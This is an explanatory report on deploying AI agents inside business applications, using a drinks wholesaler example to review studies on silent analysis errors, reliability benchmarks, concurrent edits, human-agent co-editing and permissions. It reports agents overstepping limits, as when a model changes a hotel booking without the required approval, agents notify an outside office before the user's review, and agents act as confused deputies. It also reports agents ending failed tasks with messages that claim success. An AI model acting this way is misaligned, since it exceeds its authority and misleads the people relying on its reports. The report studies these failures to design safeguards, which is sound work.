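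The company, which has more than 1,500 people in its operations, used an earlier version of VIVID for three months to process 2,375 orders. After people reviewed and corrected the agent's work, fewer than 1% of the orders had an erroneous outcome. The average time per order, including the time people spent on it, fell from about ten minutes to under two. Of the 1,300 employees who returned a valid survey, 96.92% said they worked more efficiently.

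The success rates of 59% and more than 99% come from different versions doing different work, so they don't show that human review raised success from one to the other. The first comes from a test on selected queries, many of them analytical, and the second from the error rate on completed orders. Fang and colleagues also leave to later research how often people intervened and what difference it made. If staff corrected four orders in ten, the low error rate would be due more to them than to the agent.

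There was no control group either, so the results may partly reflect other changes at the company, such as reorganised work or simpler orders. The order team shrank from 15–20 people to three, which the time saved per order can't explain by itself. At ten minutes each, 2,375 orders take about 396 hours, which is less than one full-time job over three months. The team must have done other work, or the company changed something else. The survey covers only what employees chose to report about a system their employer had introduced.

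The deployment shows that a company can use such an agent in daily work while people watch it. It is weaker evidence that the agent would work well at five in the morning, when no one is there to replace a wrong tool or correct a date.

Fang and colleagues put much of their effort into making tools faster. The five slowest business tools they measured were all analytical, and they cut the slowest from 3.7 seconds to 0.5. A background agent has less need for speed and could use the time saved to check its own results.

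### Errors that raise no alarm

If `draft_order` fails because the supplier's number no longer exists, the application returns an error and no draft appears. A wrong analysis usually produces no such error. *Towards Reliable AI Data Scientists* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "silent failure" for cases where an agent finishes without an explicit error but its output is wrong or incomplete. For example, a program based on a false assumption can run to the end and return a believable number. When an error message does appear, it often comes several steps after the mistake that caused it.

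Suppose `forecast_sales` counts bottles unless the caller asks for cases, and on Thursday the model leaves out the unit. The function returns 120, the correct number of bottles, but the model treats it as a number of cases. A pallet holds 60 cases at €15 each.

| | Unit filled in | Unit left out |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast for five days | 10 cases | 120, read as cases |
| Forecast + reserve − stock | 10 + 20 − 40 = −10 | 120 + 20 − 40 = 100 |
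| Draft order | none | two pallets, 120 cases, €1,800 |

Every function ran without an error, and every input was correct. The order is smaller than Wednesday's order for 180 cases of lemonade and below the €2,000 limit, so Ben has little reason to question it. But the wholesaler sells only two cases of this juice a day, so the order would last 60 days, and fresh juice might keep for three weeks.

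If the same mistake happened with lemonade, a forecast of 450 cases would come back as 5,400 bottles, and the agent would try to order 85 pallets for €38,250, which the spending limit would block. A spending limit therefore catches this error in products that sell quickly but can miss it in slower sellers.

A mistake in the other direction is even harder to notice. If the model misreads 450 cases of lemonade as 450 bottles, it calculates expected sales of 37.5 cases, well below the 420 in stock. It therefore saves no draft for the planners to review, and the lemonade, selling at 90 cases a day, runs out on the fifth day.

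Zhou and colleagues divide an agent's analytical work into perception, planning, execution, verification and repair, and the agent can return to any of these stages as it learns more. Perception includes looking at the data's structure and some sample values, which might have shown that the sales table counts bottles. For verification, they recommend routine checks at the important steps to catch errors before they spread.

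The wholesaler could do both with little work. `forecast_sales` could require a unit and return "120 bottles" instead of "120". Ordinary code could also compare each forecast, as the agent has interpreted it, with recent sales. If the wholesaler sold 10 cases of juice in the last five days, a forecast read as 120 cases is twelve times higher, and the agent should stop and ask. Some real jumps in demand would also trigger this check, so a planner would have to review those.

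### How reliable are data-analysis agents?

Current agents still get many business questions wrong, even when they only have to return an answer. *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* (2026) tested agents on 104 questions that required combining databases. The best agent was right 57% of the time on a single attempt. In 90% of the failures, the agent had found the right data but planned the analysis badly or carried it out incorrectly. These results date from March 2026, and newer models may do better.

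In September, *The Era by Eon Benchmark* (2026) reported on nine models that each answered 33 questions about an invented company three times. No model gave the correct median time for resolving a support ticket in any attempt. On average, the models correctly answered 6.2% of questions about which item was the largest or smallest and 7.4% of questions about time. Ana and Ben would ask both kinds. There were very few questions of each type, so the exact percentages mean little, but the failure of all nine models on a median is hard to dismiss.

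Some tests also score how an agent reached its result. *DataClawEval* (2026) usually bases 70% of the score on whether the agent's output data is correct and the rest on the quality of its work, including whether it explored the data before it began. An agent that never looked at the unit in the sales table would lose points on the second part.

### Checking the records instead of the reply

An embedded agent changes records as well as answering questions, so a test should check what it leaves in the application. *Argo-Bench* (2026), a set of 210 data tasks that includes forecasts, distinguishes tests that grade an answer from tests that grade what the agent changes or files. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) describes an earlier test of the second kind, τ-bench, which covered airline and shop bookings and compared the final database with the one a correct agent would have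 left.

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) describes ThinkingBox, a set of 507 tasks developed by Microsoft researchers and several universities. The tasks cover retail, hotel bookings, car insurance and internal support at two kinds of company. In each task, an agent talks to a simulated user and works on its own copy of a database. When it finishes, a program compares the result with the expected records. A missing change, a wrong value or an extra change counts as a failure. The agent may take any route, so it doesn't lose marks for looking things up in an unusual order.

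Someone who read only the agent's reply and the last tool result would have missed most of the failures in Microsoft's *The check that catches agent failures can also train them*, which reports 79,853 failed runs across 12 models. In 67.24% of them, the agent had called a function that changes records, received no explicit error from its last call, and ended with a message that sounded as if the task was finished. The database was wrong in 98.95% of the failures. A field held the wrong value in 77.61%, and in 43.30% the agent had made a change nobody requested.

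In one task, a traveller wanted to exchange a hotel suite for a cheaper room, which required a manager's approval. The model Qwen3.8-27B changed the booking without approval in 15 of 20 attempts. It refunded the money, marked the request as solved and told the traveller everything was done.

The wholesaler can write a similar test for its juice. The test starts with a copy of the database showing 40 cases in stock and sales of two cases a day, runs the five o'clock check and counts the new orders, which should be zero. This would catch the confusion between bottles and cases whatever the agent wrote about it. Someone has to work out the right result first, which is possible for this arithmetic but not for next week's actual sales.

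Microsoft's figures come from synthetic tasks with cooperative simulated users, so the failure rate in a real company could be higher or lower. Most of the tasks are transactions with one correct outcome, not open-ended analyses. Li and colleagues also point out that 477 of the 507 tasks are graded without checking the agent's final message, so an agent that updates the right record but describes it wrongly to the user would pass.

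### Average success and success every time

Suppose the agent handles a product correctly on 90% of mornings. If the mornings are independent, the chance that it does so eight times in a row is 0.9⁸, or about 43%. The wholesaler would then have about a 57% chance of seeing at least one error in eight days.

Agents' mistakes are often not independent. An agent might misread the unit of the same one product in ten every morning and handle the rest correctly. Its average would be 90%, and 90% of the products would get through all eight days without an error. An agent with independent mistakes could have the same average, but fewer of its products would do so. To tell the two apart, a test has to repeat each task and count how many tasks succeed every time.

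Microsoft ran each ThinkingBox task 20 times and published both figures. It also estimated the cost per reliably completed task by dividing the total cost of all runs, including failed ones, by the number of tasks that succeeded every time.

| Model | Average success | Tasks passed on all 20 attempts, of 507 | Cost per such task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.16% | 241 | $7.80 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.50% | 241 | $13.30 |
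| GPT-5.4 | 65.36% | 128 | $6.80 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.31% | 231 | $7.45 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.37% | 68 | $20.68 |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 have nearly the same average score, but Astra succeeded on every attempt at more than three times as many tasks. GPT-5.4's average is seven points higher than Astra's, but it succeeded on every attempt at far fewer tasks.

These results also show that the attempts are far from independent. If Claude Opus 5 had the same 66.5% chance on every task and every attempt, it would pass all 20 attempts at a task with a probability of 0.665²⁰, or about 0.03%, and would be expected to do so on fewer than one of the 507 tasks. It actually passed every attempt on 241 tasks, some on 160, and none on 106. Kimi-K3 passed 476 tasks at least once, more than Opus 5, but it failed at least one attempt on 408 of them.

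The score also depends on the method of counting. Li and colleagues take the share of successful attempts on each task, raise it to the twentieth power and average the results. A task with 19 successes in 20 attempts therefore contributes 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36. It contributes nothing to Microsoft's count, which includes only tasks that passed all 20 times. Kimi-K3 scores 17.60% by the first method and 13.41% by the second. Two agents' scores are comparable only if they were calculated the same way.

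Further training can make a model succeed more consistently without widening the range of tasks it can do. Microsoft trained Qwen3.8-27B further, using the check on the final records as the reward. Of the 507 tasks, the number it passed on all 20 attempts rose from 38 to 107, while the number it passed at least once fell from 453 to 446. The training tasks were similar in style but included none of the 507.

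An agent that fails predictably would be easier for the wholesaler to use. If repeated tests show that it always mishandles products sold in bottles, the application can be set to assign those products to Ana and Ben. If it mishandles a different product each morning, the planners have to check every draft it saved and every product without one.

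## When people and the agent change the same work at once

Suppose the wholesaler gives its agent an eighth function, `set_stock`, for entering deliveries. The application's record for mineral water shows 100 cases and a version number, currently 7, that goes up by one with every change. The agent reads both numbers. While the model is working, Ana books out 30 cases for a customer. The agent then adds a delivery of 50 cases to the 100 it read.

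| Step | Stock in the application | Version |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reads the record | 100 | 7 |
| Ana books out 30 cases | 70 | 8 |
| The agent writes 100 + 50 | 150 | 9 |

The warehouse actually holds 120 cases. The agent's write has erased Ana's change, and neither of them gets an error message. Engineers call this a lost update. *S-Bus* (2026) describes a test in which four agents wrote to one shared entry. In all 20 trials, the last write silently replaced the earlier ones.

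Two planners with the same form open can do this to each other without any agent. An agent makes it more likely because so much time passes between reading and writing. The gap is seconds for a short request like those to the IBM agent, and perhaps many minutes for a background job.

### Refusing a write based on an old reading

With a version check, the agent's request becomes "set the stock to 150 if the version is still 7". The version is now 8, so the application rejects the request. The agent reads the record again, finds a stock of 70 at version 8, and writes 120.

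The check and the write have to happen as one operation. In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) tested several kinds of check on a PostgreSQL database while a second program changed the same records. When the software checked and wrote in separate steps, and the second program made its change between them, 45.5% of the decisions ended in an unsafe write, the same rate as with no check.

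The check is also less reliable if the model has to include the version in its tool call, because the model may copy the number wrongly. If it writes 8 instead of 7, the check passes and the stock becomes 150 after all. In tests with three small models, checks that relied on the model's number let an unsafe write through in 4.9% of decisions. Phi-4-mini gave a different version from the one it had seen in 43.7% of its proposals, and its rate of unsafe writes was 14.7%. When the surrounding software stored the number from the original read, there were no unsafe writes. The wholesaler's harness should therefore store the version itself instead of taking it from the model.

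A version check also stops harmless changes. Say the agent is about to order three pallets of mineral water. If Ben corrects a spelling mistake on the product's record, the version goes up and the check blocks the order. The check also blocks the order if Ana has just ordered the same three pallets, and then it should. The application can tell these situations apart by testing the facts the order depends on, for example that the record shows no cases already on order.

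Zheng and colleagues compared both methods on 1,600 harmless changes. The version check blocked 80% of the actions and the check on facts blocked none. Across all the scripted decisions, which included both safe and unsafe changes, the agent completed its task safely in 38.1% of cases with the version check and 74.4% with the check on facts. The 80% reflects the mix of changes the team scripted, so another application could have far fewer false alarms. The weakness of the check on facts is that somebody has to list them. The team added five hazards that its list did not cover, and all five got through.

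A version check takes little work for a stock total, because the agent only has to read one record again. Writing down the conditions is worth the effort when an order took six model calls to prepare.

After a refusal, the agent also needs enough information to revise its change. The system in *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (2026) returns the current content, what has changed in it since the agent last read it, and a list of other things the agent read that have since changed. It then briefly reserves the file for that agent. Without the reservation, two agents could keep invalidating each other's work.

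The agent can also avoid the lost update by sending the change instead of the total. Calling `add_stock(50)` would turn Ana's 70 into 120 whatever the agent had read before. But if the connection fails after the update and the harness sends the call again, the stock becomes 170, whereas setting it to 120 twice would leave it at 120. The application can prevent this double counting by accepting each delivery number only once.

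### Locks, merges and separate drafts

A version check lets everyone work at the same time and handles conflicts when they occur. The wholesaler has other options, shown here for the same delivery.

| Method | What happens to the mineral water | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Version check | the application refuses 150, and the agent reads again and writes 120 | repeated work |
| Lock | Ana can't book out her 30 cases until the agent has finished | waiting |
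| Automatic merge | the application combines −30 and +50 and gets 120 | people may not notice that two changes met |
| Separate draft | the agent's figure waits until a planner accepts it | a planner's time, and the draft may go out of date |

Databases have used locks for decades but usually hold them for milliseconds. Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoAgent*, point out that an agent can hold one for minutes while its model produces text. In ten sets of tasks designed to cause conflicts, locking led to 0.81 deadlocks (agents each waiting for something another has locked) per trial, and the agents finished only 1.04 times as fast as by taking turns. Discarding and repeating an agent's whole task after a conflict was slower than taking turns and used 1.83 times as many tokens, the units of text by which providers charge. With no coordination, only 13% of trials gave a correct result.

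However, *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) recommends locks where the model's wasted work would be a greater loss than the missed chance to collaborate. Both papers tested agents working with other agents. People add other problems. Ana may lock a record and go to lunch, and if the agent locks her out for as long, she will be less patient than a program.

Separate drafts work well for the wholesaler's orders because a draft commits nobody until a planner sends it. But they are a bad fit for the stock figure, since there is only one warehouse and Ana needs to know what is in it now.

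### Merges that are clean and still wrong

Automatic merging works well when two changes give the same result in either order. If the stock is 100, taking away 30 and adding 50 gives 120 whichever happens first. Shared editors can use data structures called CRDTs (conflict-free replicated data types), which accept changes to any copy of a document and ensure that all the copies end up the same.

Even when everyone's copies are identical, their contents can be wrong. Suppose the lemonade order stands at 180 cases for delivery on Friday. The agent sees a warm weekend in the forecast and raises the order to 240. At the same moment, Ana moves the delivery to Monday because the supplier's driver is ill. The two changes affect different fields, so the application keeps both without flagging a conflict. The wholesaler now gets an extra pallet, at €450, that will arrive too late for the weekend.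 Neither Ana nor the agent would have made their change had they known about the other's.

Programmers call this a semantic conflict, where the changes merge cleanly but contradict each other in meaning. *CodeCRDT* (2025) had several agents write code in one document with a CRDT. No merge failed, but the combined code sometimes declared the same thing twice or referred to something that no longer existed. The paper puts such conflicts at about 5–10%, based on a manual check of 60 out of 600 runs. It also gives 20% for simple tasks and 80% for complex ones, which is hard to reconcile with that average, so it is uncertain how often these conflicts happen.

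Lyu and colleagues recorded a case on a live group of servers. One agent was replacing a faulty version of a program on three services. Another was preparing a test copy of one of those services and had read that service's settings a few seconds before the repair, so the copy ran the faulty version. Each agent changed only its own records, and each reported success. If either had finished before the other began, the copy would have been fine.

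A version check on the record being written would have missed this, because the outdated information came from a record that the second agent only read. Checking everything an agent has read would catch it, but agents read so much that many more harmless changes would stop them. Lyu and colleagues instead notify the agent of a change, and the agent uses its model to decide whether the change affects the plan. If it does, the agent repeats only the steps that relied on the old information. In their tests, this ran 1.4 times as fast as taking turns and produced nearly as many correct results. An inexpensive model was wrong about whether a notification mattered in 5% of trials. That rate could be acceptable for a draft of the wholesaler's order but is high for an order that goes straight to the supplier.

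Announcing work in advance can prevent some of these conflicts. In *AgentRoom* (2026), agents claim a file before they edit it and tell the others what they intend to do. The claims are only advisory, yet the paper reports no semantic conflicts in its main set of runs, which it attributes to the announcements rather than the underlying CRDT.

An application should tell someone when changes conflict. In *Semantic Conflict Model for Collaborative Data Structures*, Semenov and Aksenov (2026) object that CRDTs usually resolve conflicts without showing them to users. They propose recording which changes depend on which, so that the software can identify conflicts and let people resolve them openly. In the lemonade example, the application could record that the extra pallet depends on a Friday delivery. When Ana moves the date, it would then prompt her to decide what to do about the pallet.

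### CLEO: whose edit was it?

Unlike a stock figure, a half-finished web page has no correct version, so when a button has changed colour, an agent has to establish who changed it before deciding what to do. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *When to Hand Off, When to Work Together*, studied this in Figma, a design program in which several people can edit one canvas.

Their first agent took spoken requests and carried them out with 38 operations, such as drawing a rectangle or adding a shadow. Each step appeared on the canvas as it happened, next to a small figure that marked where the agent was working. Ten professional designers used it to make a section of a web page and then a whole page. All ten said they felt they were working with the agent rather than just handing it a task and reviewing the result. Watching also showed them where they could step in, and one said they wanted to "just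 jump in and show it".

But the agent tracked changes to the canvas without distinguishing the designers' edits from its own. It sometimes misread or reversed what a designer had done. Designers who ran into this stopped touching the canvas while the agent was active and saved their ideas for the interview afterwards.

The second version, called CLEO, adds three steps:

1. When a designer makes a new request, CLEO compares the canvas with its state at the end of the last job. The agent was idle in between, so any difference is the designer's work.
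2. During a job, it compares the results of its own operations with the canvas as it now stands. If it made a button blue and the button is green, it attributes the green to the designer.
3. It then decides whether to change its plan. By default it keeps the plan, and it updates it only if the designer's action conflicts with the general direction. Its instructions forbid it to delete or reverse a designer's edit unless the designer asks.

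A language model carries out all three steps by following written instructions, so it can get them wrong. CLEO receives detailed information only about the top level of the canvas, so changes to nested elements, such as a label inside a button inside a card, are harder to attribute. Son and colleagues did not measure how often CLEO attributed changes to the right author.

The wholesaler's application can save an attribution, a record of which person or agent made each change, as CrabOS does. It can tell Ana's edits from the agent's because hers arrive through her login and the agent's arrive through its functions. This doesn't work when the agent clicks through Ana's own browser session.

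### What the designers did while CLEO worked

Twelve other designers used CLEO for two main tasks, lasting 30 and 40 minutes. Within two days of starting, they also watched recordings of their sessions and explained what they had been doing. The study covers 255 turns, each made up of one request and all the work the agent did in response.

| What the designer did during the turn | Share of turns |
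|---|---|
| Watched the agent | 70.20% |
| Left it alone and did something else | 69.41% |
| Worked at the same time on the agent's task or its output | 33.73% |
| Gave a further instruction or a new task | 26.67% |
| Stopped the agent | 7.06% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because a designer could do several of these things in one turn. Designers worked alongside the agent in 86 turns and stopped it in 18. In another 76 turns they handed over the task and paid no further attention to it.

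Some designers stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task or its work had got worse. But in 14.51% of turns a designer wanted to see or use a result before the agent had finished, and in 9.80% the work had reached a stage where the designer wanted to refine details. Son and colleagues conclude that people would still want to work alongside a more capable agent, though perhaps less often to correct it. Designers who did not yet know what the agent could do tended to watch until the end, even when they saw a reason to intervene.

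The study doesn't show how much CLEO's new steps contributed, because no group used the old version on the same tasks and the first study gives no comparable percentages. The participants were all experienced designers working on a canvas, where a half-finished object does little harm. In other applications, unfinished work such as a half-finished order could do more harm.

### Three readings of one edit

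Suppose the wholesaler's agent is drafting Friday's orders for ten drinks when Ben opens the list and makes an edit. Even if the agent can tell that the edit is Ben's, it still has to decide what the edit means for its own work. Son and colleagues distinguish between feedback on the agent's work, separate work, and work on a shared task.

If Ben lowers the lemonade order from 180 cases to 120 because a festival has been cancelled, he is correcting the agent. It should keep his 120 and revise the rest of its plan, since the cancellation probably affects the other nine drinks too.

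Ben might instead copy the lemonade draft to see what a larger order would cost. The copy is independent work, so the agent should leave it alone, finish the original and not count the copy as a second order.

Ben might also draft the iced tea order himself while the agent is working on the lemonade order. The agent should then take iced tea off its list and account for his order wherever it affects the others, such as in how many pallets will fit on the lorry.

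The application may record the same edit when Ben has different reasons for making it. Ben could have lowered the lemonade order because one customer cancelled, which has nothing to do with the other drinks. An agent that took this for a general correction would cut the other nine orders for no reason. If Ben lowered the order because of the festival and the agent changed only the lemonade, the other nine orders would be too large, but Ben would find them as the agent had first drafted them. The safer default is to keep Ben's edit, apply it only where he made it, and ask before extending it.

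Son and colleagues suggest that an agent consider what the person acted on as well as what changed. For example, copying a draft is a sign of separate work, while completing an item from the agent's list is a sign of shared work. The researchers based these proposals on their study but have not tested them.

### The gap between looking and acting

All these conflicts require some time to pass between the agent's reading and its action. In the mineral water case, the agent's reading was correct but later became outdated, unlike a price feed that is already late when the agent reads it. Agents that operate a screen from outside have the same problem with windows and buttons. Su, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch*, cite an average gap of 6.51 seconds between observation and action on OSWorld, a set of test tasks on desktop computers. In that time, a dialog can open over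 the button the agent is about to click.

The NightWatch system runs a second, much smaller model beside the agent to watch the screen continuously and answer fixed questions, such as whether a dialog has appeared or the page is still loading. Ordinary code compares the answers with thresholds. It can interrupt the main model if a change has made its reasoning obsolete, cancel an action whose target has gone, and start the next step as soon as the screen has settled. Without the second model, the agent would wait for a fixed time after each action, however quickly the page loaded.

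NightWatch has so far improved speed more clearly than success rates. On 100 OSWorld tasks, it cut the time spent on everything except the model's reasoning by 33%. The agent completed 68.0% of the tasks with NightWatch and 66.3% without it, which the researchers treat as no real difference. On 49 web tasks where the page changes by itself, the success rate rose from 39.5% to 44.2% with a large model, or about two more tasks, but did not rise with a small one.

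An embedded agent can get the same warning with less work, because the application can send it a message when a record changes, as the IBM system does for changes on a page. The warning can save the agent from finishing work that is already useless, but protecting the record still requires a version check inside the write. NightWatch examines the screen just before an action, and something can still change before the click. The separate check in the database tests failed because of the same kind of gap.

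A person at the same computer makes the gap harder to manage. *OpenGCUA* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that shares a Mac with its user, who may be typing in another window, so the agent can't assume that it caused every change on the screen. Where it can, it operates elements in background windows without moving the user's pointer, and it is supposed to coordinate with the user before it takes over the window in front. The first results cover completion and cost on four tasks, so they don't show how often the agent got in the user's way.

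### Cursors, marked edits and comments

People who share a document can usually see one another's cursors, which helps them avoid editing the same sentence at once. In *It Felt a Bit Eerie*, Yin, Chiang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a cursor for the agent does the same. They asked 48 people to write a short opinion piece about smartphones with help from an agent. One version of the agent made suggestions only on request. A second made them while the person was writing. A third did the same, but with a cursor that moved through the text and typed each suggestion letter by letter. Each participant used one version for the opinion piece and tried the other two on other short pieces.

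Several participants found the cursor useful because it showed them where the agent was working, so they could carry on elsewhere. It also made people feel watched. One said it was "like someone else is reading my text", another typed faster because the cursor seemed to be chasing them, and others stopped mid-sentence to see what it would do.

On a questionnaire about the agent as a partner, the version that interrupted with a cursor averaged 77.4, the version that waited for a request averaged 76.3, and the version that interrupted without a cursor averaged 64.7. With 16 people per version, the difference between the two interrupting versions was of borderline statistical significance. The version that waited also avoided the complaint that the agent kept suggesting things the writer was about to say anyway.

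The cursor also moved as if a person were reading, although the agent read the whole text at once in every version. A plain label on a record, such as "agent is preparing this order", would show Ben where the agent is working without suggesting that somebody is watching him. The study did not include such a label, so this is a guess.

In all three versions, the editor highlighted the agent's suggestions and let the writer accept or reject them, so the study can't show what difference the highlighting made. The researchers had first considered letting the agent change the text directly, but dropped the idea after a trial in which eight colleagues played the agent and, out of politeness, mostly left the writer's words alone.

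*A Framework of User Experience Principles for Human-AI Agent Interaction* (Paimann, Valarini and Juhl, 2026) recommends showing whether a person or an agent added a piece of content, and which of them reviewed it. The recommendation comes from interviews and surveys at the software company SAP, and its effect was not measured. Such labels would still be useful to the wholesaler, because without them Ana might assume that Ben had checked an order that the agent wrote and nobody had reviewed.

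Having the agent answer in comments keeps it further from the text. *Collaborative Document Editing with Multiple Users and AI Agents* (Lehmann, 2025) describes a shared editor where agents answer this way and everyone can see who has given an agent which task. Thirty people in 14 teams used it for a week on their own writing projects. They fitted the agents into their existing habits of authorship and control and did not treat them as team members. They also regarded an agent's profile, which defines how it behaves, as belonging to the person who wrote it. If Ana sets up an agent for her suppliers, Ben may hesitate to adjust it even though the application lets him.

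*DocuTeam* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gave the agents more initiative but still kept them out of the text. Several agents watch a document in the note-taking program Notion and open a discussion beside a passage when a change raises a problem. The user can then move useful ideas into the document. Twenty people used this system and an ordinary side panel to plan events. With DocuTeam they sent 46% fewer messages to direct the discussion and made 39% more changes to the document, and independent judges rated the plans as more novel, relevant and specific. The mental effort participants reported did not differ significantly, but with DocuTeam they spent less of it managing the agents and more reading what the agents had written.

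## Whose permissions the agent uses

Suppose the wholesaler restricts access to supplier prices. Ana can see them because she negotiates with the suppliers, but Ben can't. Both planners give the agent work, and it needs prices to calculate what an order will cost. Whenever the agent calls `get_price`, the application has to determine whose permissions to check.

The agent can use the permissions of the person who made the request, so that the application treats its calls as that person's own. It can instead have its own account, with permissions that an administrator sets. The application can also combine the two and allow a call only if both the agent's account and the requester have permission to make it.

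| Arrangement | Ben asks what lemonade costs | The five o'clock run, with no user present | Ana wants 180 cases, Ben wants 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowed rights | the application refuses | the agent has no rights to borrow unless somebody left a standing permission | both may ask, so the later request wins |
| Own account | the agent answers €7.50 | it runs with the account's rights | the same, and the history may name only the agent |
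| Combined | the application refuses | it runs with the account's rights, limited to those of a named owner | the same, but the history names each requester |

An agent that borrows its user's rights can have more than the job needs. If Ana can change a supplier's bank details, so can the agent whenever she asks it something. Giving the agent its own account can leave that right out, but then everyone who can talk to the agent can use it to do whatever the account allows. The combined arrangement applies the narrower rights at each call, but somebody has to maintain two sets of them. Microsoft's Autopilots seem to use this arrangement, but the company's definition leaves open which rights apply when the agent's and the user's differ.

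### The confused deputy

If the agent uses its own account, Ben gets the price without breaking into anything. Engineers call such an agent a confused deputy, meaning that someone with narrower rights has induced it to use its wider ones. The name comes from a 1988 article by Norm Hardy. *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) retells his example, in which a compiler, a program that translates code, had permission to write statistics into a protected directory. A user told it to save debugging output under the name of another file in that directory. The user had no right to touch that file, but the compiler did, and overwrote it.

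*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives an office example. An employee who is not allowed to open the personnel database asks an agent for everyone's salary, and the agent, which has access for administrative work, looks them up. To prevent this, the application has to check whether the employee is allowed to see salaries. Checking the employee's login is not enough, because the login is genuine.

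Hardy's compiler followed fixed rules. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that an agent's decision, by contrast, depends on its prompt and can vary from one run to the next, and that its authority comes from several places, including users, the company and other agents. In the paper's example, a user allows an agent to read invoices, and the agent passes part of the job to a finance agent without passing on the read-only limit. The payment service then receives a valid credential and cannot detect that the user never authorised a payment. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) therefore requires each step's authority to be traceable to a grant from a person.

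### What may go on the shared board

Ana and Ben have a board in the application where they leave questions for the agent, and both can read the answers. Checking the agent and the requester is not enough there, because an answer to Ana also reaches Ben. The agent may use a piece of data only if its own grant covers it, the requester may see it, and so may everyone who will see the result:

usable data = agent's grant ∩ requester's rights ∩ rights of every viewer

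The symbol ∩ means "intersection", the items that appear in all the sets.

| Data | Agent | Ana | Ben | Private answer to Ana | Answer to Ana on the board |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lemonade stock | yes | yes | yes | usable | usable |
| Supplier price | yes | yes | no | usable | not usable |
| Ana's salary | no | yes | no | not usable | not usable |

If Ana asks privately how much lemonade to order and what it will cost, the agent can tell her 180 cases at €7.50, or €1,350. If she asks on the board, it can give only the number of cases. The requester's rights matter even when they won't read the result. Otherwise Ben could ask the agent to order from the cheaper supplier and learn from the order which one it is.

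The application should apply the rule before the model reads anything. Liu (2026), in *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory*, argues that filtering the answer is too late, because the model has already read the fact and may use it in ways the filter doesn't recognise. So the application should refuse the call to `get_price` when the answer will go on the board. The agent can still draft the order, because `draft_order` can look up the price in ordinary code and check the total against the €2,000 limit without showing the model the price or the total.

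Liu's own rule covers facts that an agent picks up in conversation, which have no access list. The agent records each fact with a list of the people present, and can use it later only if everyone present at that time is on the list. The messaging service supplies the list. If it can't establish who is present, the agent uses only public facts. A board also keeps old posts, so an assistant who joins next month could read an answer written for Ana and Ben. The wholesaler would have to hide older posts from new members or check their rights to each one.

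Liu tested the rule on 10,000 artificial conversation histories. No forbidden fact entered any of the 200,000 contexts that his two systems assembled, whereas a search that ignored the audience put forbidden facts into 82% of its contexts. The absence of forbidden facts follows from the design, so it mainly confirms that the code works as designed. The rule also did not deprive the agent of useful memories. With it, the agent found 97% of the relevant facts that the people present were entitled to, against 67% for the unrestricted search, in which other people's facts took up some of the five places available. A simpler program that picked the best 20 facts and then removed the forbidden ones did equally well, so the wholesaler may not need anything elaborate. Liu worked alone and used one model for the answers. If the system misidentifies someone, it will apply the rule to the wrong person.

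### Allowed to see it, but not here

The intersection rule can approve a message that is unsuitable. *AgentPrivArena* (2026) reports a test in which an agent replied to its user's father in a shared channel. The agent's first draft left out the confidential case notes it had read but addressed him as "Dad", which would have told the whole channel that he and the user were related. A filter for personal data would have missed this. A checking step caught it, and the agent posted the same reply with his first name in place of "Dad".

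Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues (2026), in *PiSAs*, separate the question of who may see a fact from whether it belongs in the task at hand. They wrote 265 workplace scenarios in which a team shares one agent system, and labelled every fact on both counts. A colleague arranging a meeting may need to know that someone is busy from ten to eleven, but not that the reason is a medical appointment. Nobody in the scenarios tries to steal information, and every task can be completed without a leak.

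Even the best models tested did not reliably limit information to the right people and purposes. They leaked facts that looked relevant to the task more often than clearly irrelevant ones. Giving each user a separate agent reduced the violations considerably, but largely because the agents shared less of everything, including what the task required. Human reviewers agreed with only 80.6% of the labels for who may see a fact, so some of the "leaks" are debatable.

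### Figures that reveal other figures

Ben can work out a hidden price if he can see what the agent calculated from it. Wednesday's draft appears in his list with 180 cases and a total of €1,350, so he can divide to get the price of €7.50 per case. Under Liu's rule, anything made from several sources can be seen only by people who may see all of those sources. Ana and Ben may both see the quantity, but only Ana may see the price, so only she may see the total. The application can split the draft and show Ben the number of cases without the total.

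This only works if the system records what went into a summary. *Authorization Before Context* (Liu, 2026) describes an earlier design that withheld some summaries from everyone except the agent's owner because those summaries combined facts without recording where each came from.

It also doesn't stop people from combining figures they are allowed to see. Suppose the wholesaler shows all its staff a running total of spending on drinks. The total is €4,000 before Ana sends the lemonade order and €5,350 afterwards, so Ben can again work out that the order cost €1,350. Updating the total once a month would mix the order with many others and make the price much harder to work out. Ben can also use the spending limit to estimate the price. If an order for four pallets goes through and one for five waits for approval, he knows that 240 cases cost at most €2,000 and 300 cost more, so each case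 costs between €6.67 and €8.33.

An agent can also disclose information by describing data without quoting it. *MasDrift* (2026) reports a test in which a user asked for an audit of customer-support messages that might contain sensitive data and wanted to review the findings before anyone sent them out. The agents notified an outside compliance office anyway. Two of their messages to the office contained findings, so the office learned which customers had which kinds of sensitive data on file.

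Refusals can also disclose information. *Harness-MU* (2026) instructs its model to decline politely and not to say "only this person can access this", because that reveals who has access. Hiding who has access makes sense for salaries or a secret merger, but it protects very little in a company with two planners, where Ben would be better off knowing he can ask Ana.

### One user's memory in another user's session

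Many agents save notes to improve their later work. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) describes an agent that learns a scientist's preferred methods and writes them into a playbook for the whole research group. When a colleague later asks what the group is doing, the agent summarises the playbook and reveals the scientist's unpublished work. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study, MemLeak, that traces such disclosures to searches across everyone's notes.

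Shared notes can also lead an agent to act in the wrong account. To test this, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Credential Is It?*, gave agents a shared memory with 763 logins from 99 simulated users. For 84.7% of the apps that a task needed, the top five search results included another person's login, but the agents rarely used it. In the ordinary tests, one of the DeepSeek models used another person's login in none of 60 runs with one style of note and in three of 60 with another.

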